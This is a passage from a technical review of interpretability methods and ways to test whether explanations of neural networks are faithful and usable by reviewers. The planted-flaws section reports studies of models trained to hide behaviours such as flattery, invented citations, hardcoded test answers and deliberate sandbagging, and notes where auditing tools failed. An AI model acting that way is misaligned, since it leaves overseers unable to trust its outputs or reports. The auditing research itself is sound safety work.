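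Transcoders did better than neurons on very specific concepts. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder had a feature whose strongest example contained the phrase, while almost no single neuron did. Transcoder features also kept a consistent meaning over a wider range of activations. On a prompt about the Russian word for "red", Gemma activated three polysemantic neurons, and the transcoder combined neurons into features specific to red. The researchers aren't sure to what extent the model itself represents such features. A builder should start with the neurons, add a transcoder if they are too polysemantic, and train it at least twice to see which features recur.

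### How stable the features are when a sentence changes

Ladner and Althoff measured how much the 20 most active features change when someone rewords a sentence. They replaced one word with a dictionary synonym, replaced every content word before the target token, or had a language model rephrase the whole sentence. Their measure of overlap is

J = (features in both lists) ÷ (features in either list)

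If two lists of 20 have 10 features in common, J is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives averages over all layers.

| Model | Substitute | One word | All content words | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
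| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

After a full rephrasing, about 5 to 14 of the 20 features remain, depending on the model and the substitute. The falls of 73% and 95% that the paper reports are for the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder. All the values come from rewordings that the researchers tried, so other rewordings could reduce the overlap further.

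Some of this instability comes from GPT-2, which changed its prediction of the next token on 21% of the one-word replacements. When the model's computation changes, an accurate substitute's features should change too. Some dictionary synonyms may also have altered the meaning. A substitute that always showed the same 20 features would score a perfect 1 but be useless, so overlap is informative only alongside a measure of how well the substitute matches the model.

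### Proving a limit on the gap

Ladner and Althoff also proved limits on the mismatch. For a transcoder, the property is

|MLP(x) − TC(x)| ≤ δ in every entry, for every x in a set

The set is a region around the activations that reworded versions of a sentence produce at one layer. A verifier treats the MLP block and the transcoder as one network that outputs their difference, and computes the smallest upper bound δ it can prove on the size of that difference. An attack searches the set for the input with the largest difference. If the attack finds a difference of 0.6 and the verifier proves a bound of 1.0, the true maximum is between 0.6 and 1.0. For an autoencoder, the method is the same, with x in place of MLP(x).

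In layer 1 of GPT-2, the autoencoder's proven gap was typically below 1, about as much as rewording moves the model's own residual stream. The gap grew in later layers, and loose bounds from the verifier can't be the only explanation, because the attacks also found larger differences there. Gaps were generally larger for transcoders, which have to imitate a computation instead of copying a vector.

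The researchers then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the range of possible errors over the whole region, much as certified training does for classifiers. The proven limit fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell by 81%, to 13.9. But the verifier could prove survival under every change within the region for only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features.

This is possible because δ limits the error in the autoencoder's output. That output is a sum over features, and different features can add up to nearly the same vector. The input vectors also differ within the region, so some features should change. Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number mainly to GPT-2's own instability, which seems plausible. The number is a guaranteed minimum, so more features may survive in practice.

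Each proof covers only one layer. Joining them would require all possible outputs from each block to fall inside the region covered by the next block's proof. For the layer-6 autoencoder, the region was still about five times too small. Even a perfect proof of this kind wouldn't show that the substitute has a feature for everything the reviewer cares about.

### Bridges to a weight-sparse model

A weight-sparse model is easier to interpret than a dense one but takes far more compute to train to the same ability. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* also tries training a sparse model as a partner to an existing dense one. Before every attention and MLP block, a small pair of maps called a bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back.

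Training the sparse model only to predict text isn't enough, because it could do so differently from the dense model. The team therefore also trained the bridges to convert activations accurately, and ran hybrids of the two models, whose predictions had to match the dense model's. For example, a hybrid might process a prompt with the first two layers of the dense model, convert the activations with a bridge, and use the sparse model for the remaining layers.

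The team tested this with two edits to a four-layer dense model, each made through a different four-layer sparse model paired with it. First, they gave the models code containing a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they set the channel for quotation mark type to its value for a single mark, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

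The second edit used a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. On the line "return True", the team set this channel to its value for "while True". This made the dense model more likely to add a colon instead of starting a new line, but the effect was weaker.

These edits show that a channel in the sparse model can identify a direction that influences the dense model, but not that the dense model computes the type of mark in the same way. A more demanding test would use the sparse circuit to predict an unexpected mistake, then check whether the dense model makes it. The team also chose the two channels by hand and calls the work preliminary.

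Training a sparse partner to cover everything a frontier model does would take far too much compute, so the team proposes training one only on a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception, refusal or goal-seeking. A reviewer could then answer a specific question with much less compute. The training text is hard to choose, because the bridge may be inaccurate on forms of deception that the text doesn't include.

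### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition looks for simple parts in the model's own weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write all of a network's weights θ as a sum:

θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

Each part is a full set of weights for the network, though most of its entries may be close to zero. Suppose, for example, that a model stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. Ideally, a single part would contain all the weights for that fact, and removing that part would affect only inputs where the model uses the fact.

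Their method has three objectives: the parts should add up to the original weights, a few parts should be enough to reproduce the output on any given input, and each part should be simple, involving few directions and layers. In three toy networks with known mechanisms, the method recovered those mechanisms with small errors. But each part takes as much memory as the entire network, and the results depend heavily on the training settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced both problems and decomposed slightly larger models.

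Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 version, VPD, was the first to decompose a full language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. It splits each table of weights into parts that read one direction and write one direction:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Δ is what the parts fail to capture, and training keeps it small. A second network estimates how important each part is on each token, from 0 to 1. Training then weakens or removes the unimportant parts in many combinations, some random and some chosen by an adversary to change the output the most, and requires the output to stay the same. Further penalties favour parts that the model rarely needs.

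Pruned circuits can be misleading when parts cancel each other out, and testing combinations guards against this. Suppose one part adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that removes all the unimportant parts together could discard them. VPD has to count both as important because removing either one alone changes the score.

The model needed an average of 205 parts per token, out of about 10,000 in use. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different selections of parts. The last column gives the share of the original training compute at which the model had the same loss.

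| Parts kept (without Δ) | Loss (nats) | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The parts together are almost equivalent to the model, but the few that explain a given token approximate it much less closely. For the same number of active units, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did with their usual training. This advantage disappeared when the methods had matching objectives, although VPD was more robust when the test differed from the training.

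The decomposition also fails against a strong adversary. The divergence from the original predictions (0 means identical) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant parts, and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that some sensitivity is acceptable, since an adversary can exploit random interference in parts that ordinary inputs don't use, but they don't know how much. A reviewer who plans to combine explanations of many prompts needs to know this limit, because a part that seems unnecessary on one prompt may matter once other parts are missing.

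VPD has a clear advantage over transcoders because it also works on attention. It found a pair of parts that makes several attention heads attend to recent tokens, which someone studying one head at a time could miss.

To test their understanding, the researchers rewrote a part involved in emoticons so that the model would continue them with the letter "o". They picked this example because it looked easy. The edit worked, but ordinary training on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. Training on 10 examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere.

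A forum post by the same authors, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". That seems optimistic given the results against the adversary. A commenter doubts that large transformers are sparse enough for explanations of this kind, but thinks such explanations may exist for small ones.

Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the compute needed by decomposing only what the model does on chosen inputs and leaving everything else to one large catch-all part. They extracted the parts of a four-layer model that process CSS, the language that styles web pages, using about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition. In a 12-layer model, they removed and rewired memorized sequences with negligible side effects. The method would suit a reviewer with a narrow question,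 but it leaves the catch-all part unexplained.

### Sparse Weight Decomposition

In Sparse Weight Decomposition, where a product of two sparse tables AB replaces a trained table W, Yan and colleagues choose A and B to minimize

average of ‖Wx − ABx‖², with at most K nonzero weights in A and B together

The average is over activations x from a sample of text, so an error in a weight counts more if it changes the output more on that text. If one input is usually around 10 and another around 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the first input's weight changes the output by about 1, while the same error in the second's changes it by about 0.01.

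The method can also work without text, by making AB as close as possible to W itself. With 75% fewer nonzero weights, this version had a relative error of 0.37 in the weights of one GPT-2 table, compared with 0.42 for the version that used activations. But the version that used activations predicted text better when the tables were very sparse.

For single tables in models of up to 27 billion parameters, the factors matched the accuracy of transcoders and other trained substitutes using less than 1% as much data. In GPT-2, they needed only a few thousand tokens, while the alternatives needed about a million. The resulting circuits also had fewer connections. Exact factorizations with dense tables needed more connections, so the reduction comes from sparsity and not just from splitting the table in two.

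Errors add up when the method replaces every table, so the researchers retrained the nonzero values in the GPT-2 experiment described earlier. This retraining rewarded correct predictions of the text, not agreement with the original GPT-2. The retrained model may therefore be a good language model that computes some things differently from the original, and a reviewer studying the original should check each finding in that model.

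The factors aren't unique either, because different sample texts, starting points or limits on the number of weights can give different units. Yan and colleagues recommend using the method alongside tests of behaviour, not as a certificate of safety.

### When to attach a substitute and when to retrain

Attaching a substitute makes sense if the model is too expensive to retrain and the reviewer wants to find the parts involved in a particular behaviour. The reviewer can use the substitute to identify candidate parts, then ablate or edit them in the original. Sparse Weight Decomposition takes little compute and is a good way to start on a few tables, while targeted parameter decomposition is better suited to behaviour that spans several attention heads.

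If the reviewer needs a guarantee, a substitute helps only when someone has proved how much its output can differ from the original's. Suppose the bank keeps its dense network f and fits an additive model g to it. A verifier proves that their scores differ by at most 0.2 for every applicant in a given range. If the lowest score from g in that range is 0.7, then f never scores below 0.5, so the bank accepts all these applicants.

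Even if g follows the income rule, f may not. If a higher income raises g by 0.1, f could still fall by 0.3, because g might be 0.2 too low before the change and 0.2 too high after it. Proving that g is always within 0.2 of f also requires analyzing the dense network, which may be as hard as proving the income rule for f directly.

Retraining is the better choice for a network this small. If g is accurate enough, the bank can make its decisions with g instead of f, and the difference between them no longer matters. For a large model, the case for retraining is strongest when the substitute's error on the relevant inputs is big enough to change the reviewer's answer, or when its important features change with every random seed.

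## Testing whether the result can be reviewed

Someone has to check that the explanations are right and that reviewers can use them, whether the builder imposes a structure or attaches a substitute. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort, because there is little point in studying how people use an explanation that can't predict the network's behaviour.

### Prediction on new kinds of input

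An explanation can pass tests on familiar inputs and fail on new ones, as Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. An attention head finds the matching bracket by comparing lists of numbers. The researchers compressed these lists to as few as four numbers each, as people often do to make them readable.

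The simplified network almost always gave the same answer as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. It often disagreed with the original on new arrangements, even though the original was still nearly perfect on them. A reviewer who relied on the simplified network would therefore have underestimated how well the original handles new arrangements.

Another simplification made the head attend only to its best match. This version was faithful to the original on new arrangements. On deeper nesting than in training, it was slightly more accurate than the original, so a reviewer relying on it would have overestimated the network. In models trained on Java code, simplified heads matched the originals less well on other programming languages, but about equally well on more deeply nested Java.

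The reviewer should therefore test the explanation on several new kinds of input. If the bank's developers wrote it after studying salaried applicants, the reviewer could try self-employed people, pensioners and applicants with no credit history. The reviewer should write down the explanation's predictions before running the network, including any failures it implies. Even if all the predictions are correct, the network might be reaching its answers in a different way from the one the explanation describes, and only a test of its internals can reveal this.

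### Ablation and causal scrubbing

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the missing activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on every input, and later neurons stop working if it falls below 4. Setting the activation to zero breaks the network, even though the neuron carries no information about the input. Mean ablation avoids this by leaving the activation at 5. But if a neuron's activation is always either −1 or 1, its mean may be 0, which later layers never normally receive from it. Resampling ablation copies the neuron's activation from a randomly chosen input, so the replacement is always a value the neuron produces on some input.

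Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. For example, some replaced a part's output everywhere, while others replaced it only along particular connections. When Miller and colleagues retested published circuits, such small changes often altered the faithfulness scores significantly, so a score is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports the ablation method.

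Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* turns resampling into a systematic test. The researcher first states which parts of the network carry out which steps of a simpler computation. In one example with three input numbers, the hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D checks whether either was. Under this hypothesis, part C and the third number don't matter.

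If the hypothesis is right, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, makes every replacement the hypothesis allows, and repeats this with many random choices. If the network's performance drops, the hypothesis is missing something important.

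Passing doesn't prove the hypothesis, as Redwood Research acknowledges. One way a false explanation can pass is through parts that cancel. Suppose the bank's network computes

score = J + P + Q

J is 1 for applicants with a stable job and −1 for the rest. P is −4 for applicants in one postcode, Q is 4 for applicants who rent, and each is 0 for everyone else. In the test files, half the applicants live in that postcode. Everyone in that half rents and nobody in the other half does, so P and Q add up to 0 for every applicant. A developer claims that J is the whole circuit.

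| What the tester does to P and Q | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| Sets both to zero | None |
| Sets both to their averages, −2 and 2 | None |
| Copies both from the same random applicant | None |
| Copies each from a different random applicant | About half change by 4 |
| Sets only P to zero | Scores in the postcode rise by 4 |

The first three tests support the false circuit. Redwood Research's causal scrubbing algorithm would too, because it uses the same random input for all the supposedly unimportant parts that feed into one step. But a homeowner in that postcode with a stable job scores 1 − 4 + 0 = −3, so the bank refuses someone the circuit would accept.

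A limited adversarial search over the discarded parts, like the one proposed for pruned circuits, would find this error. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) instead looks for the worst inputs by comparing the circuit's output with the network's on a large sample and reporting the largest differences. This comparison would expose the bank's false circuit only if the sample included a homeowner from the postcode or a renter from elsewhere.

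### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can pass all these tests and still consist of parts that the network needs for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the largest estimated effect. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected for at least half of the examples.

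They measured consistency as the share of each example's list that the task's circuit covers. For specificity, they used

gap = (accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit) − (average accuracy lost by ablating another task's circuit)

If ablating the "addition circuit" lowers the addition score by 60 points and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 59 on average, the gap is only 1 point, and the circuit is hardly specific to addition.

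| Units in the circuit | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large components recur across examples but aren't specific to one task, mainly because circuits for different tasks share the same MLP blocks. Neuron circuits are usually specific to one task but vary from example to example. Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder features in one model and got results similar to those for neurons.

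Low consistency means that a reviewer can't take a neuron circuit found on a few examples as an account of the whole task. The circuit isn't necessarily wrong, since different sums may really use different neurons. The circuits also depended on the method used to estimate effects. Circuits found by two methods on the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 (where 1 means identical circuits), while circuits found by one of these methods on two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

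Comparing a circuit with random sets of connections is a weaker test, because a circuit made of parts that every task needs would probably pass it too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100.

### Planted flaws

In a planted-flaw test, someone trains a known fault into a network and reviewers try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and one correct guess counted as a success.

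The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the target model's internals. It used a second model to write many varied texts for the target to continue.

Tools that use a model's internals helped less. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the milder of two kinds of secrecy training. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. After the stronger secrecy training, they lowered success by about 4 percentage points.

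Part of the problem was that the agent used the evidence poorly. One model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the answers to tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a newer agent might get more out of the same tools.

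These success rates don't measure false alarms, because every model in the benchmark had a flaw. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a human team had to identify which of five models, three of them harmless, were deliberately underperforming on tests of ability. With access to the models' activations, the team classified only one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. When the team could also retrain the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

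Neither experiment used networks designed to be analyzable, so they don't show how much structure helps. A builder could find out by planting a dependence on postcode in half the copies of a structured network and half the copies of an ordinary one. Reviewers who don't know which copies are flawed would then spend equal time on each kind of network. The results should also report false alarms, since finding nine of ten flawed copies means little if the reviewers also flag eight of ten clean ones.

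Success would show that reviewers can find this kind of flaw. Flaws that arise naturally may be harder to find, because planting a flaw by training narrowly on one behaviour can leave unusually clear traces.

### Human reviewers

A structure that looks readable to its designer may not help anyone else. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, and some people also saw the model's formula, which had either two or eight inputs.

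People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely. In the first experiment, people who saw a formula were less likely to correct the model when it badly overestimated the prices of apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The extra detail seems to have distracted them, because the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out the unusual layout.

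Concept bottlenecks have had mixed results too. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested them with 12 doctors and trainees diagnosing skin conditions and 104 people playing blackjack. Seeing the concepts improved the blackjack players' decisions. When the model was accurate, players who saw the concepts chose the right move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the model's suggestion.

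Letting people correct the concepts, supposedly the main advantage of a bottleneck, did not significantly improve accuracy in either group. In the medical study, participants who made corrections were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%, though 12 people are too few to detect a small benefit. The corrections often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's answer, which suggests that the model weighted the concepts differently than people do.

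Asking reviewers whether they understand a network isn't a good substitute for these experiments. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), only some participants predicted a simulated AI's behavior well above chance, even when the explanations were fully correct. Some of those who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, and a reviewer can't know in advance whether an explanation is fully correct.

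Bad explanations can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting an image classifier's behavior than no explanation did. Even a good explanation may add little to what people can already see. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed two earlier studies and found that explanations helped people detect deceptive text but added little when they judged whether a text was positive or negative.

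The bank should randomly assign loan officers to work with or without the explanation, and include cases where the network is wrong. It should measure how many of the network's mistakes each group corrects and how many of the network's correct decisions each group wrongly changes.

### Compact proofs

The most demanding test is to turn an explanation into a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP block. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to.

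Running a model on all 16.8 million possible sequences proves its exact accuracy. Knowing how the model works allows much shorter proofs. For the sequence (5, 20, 63, 11), checking related sequences with at most three different numbers, such as (5, 5, 63, 11) and (20, 20, 63, 11), is enough. This works because attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of wrong numbers can't make the model's output worse than the worst of them would alone.

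| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in the attention weights | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof uses the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. A wrong explanation can therefore make the proven accuracy too low but never too high, even if some parts happen to cancel. Gross and colleagues found that, among short proofs of similar length, those whose explanations matched the model more closely tended to prove higher accuracy.

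Even a good explanation can fail this test. When one short proof used a cruder estimate for a path that hardly affects the output, it guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%. Small unexplained errors in several tables of weights can combine into a huge worst-case error, much as interval bounds grow from layer to layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice.

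Later researchers have tried to extend the method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for judging explanations from any source. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to derive a proof from a crosscoder, so that nobody has to write one by hand for every model. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features for several layers. In a model with 33 million parameters, the proof's bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

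Much of the error in the MLP layers came from several features acting on the same neuron. The researchers added a training penalty that favours one dominant feature per neuron. Keeping only each neuron's dominant feature then preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance in the middle layer, compared with 10% without the penalty. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead searches automatically for circuits with provable guarantees.

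For now, compact proofs are practical only for very small networks. They also concern average accuracy over a stated set of inputs, so a reviewer with a proof of 95% accuracy still doesn't know which inputs make up the other 5%.

### A checklist for developers' claims

| Developer's claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The explanation predicts behaviour in new situations | Predictions written in advance fail on a new kind of input |
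| Nothing outside this circuit matters for the behaviour | Removing some combination of the other parts changes the output |
| The circuit belongs to this task | Ablating other tasks' circuits does as much damage |
| The circuit describes the whole task | Few of its units recur from one example to the next |
| The description tells you when a neuron is active | It fails on near misses that its author hadn't seen |
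| Each concept score carries only the named concept | The scores predict postcode better than the true concept labels do |
| Reviewers would notice a hidden flaw | They miss planted flaws, or flag clean copies just as often |
| The design helps people catch mistakes | People without the explanation correct as many |
| The explanation accounts for the network's accuracy | A proof that assumes the worst about everything unexplained guarantees far less |
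| No input in the set breaks the rule | One counterexample |
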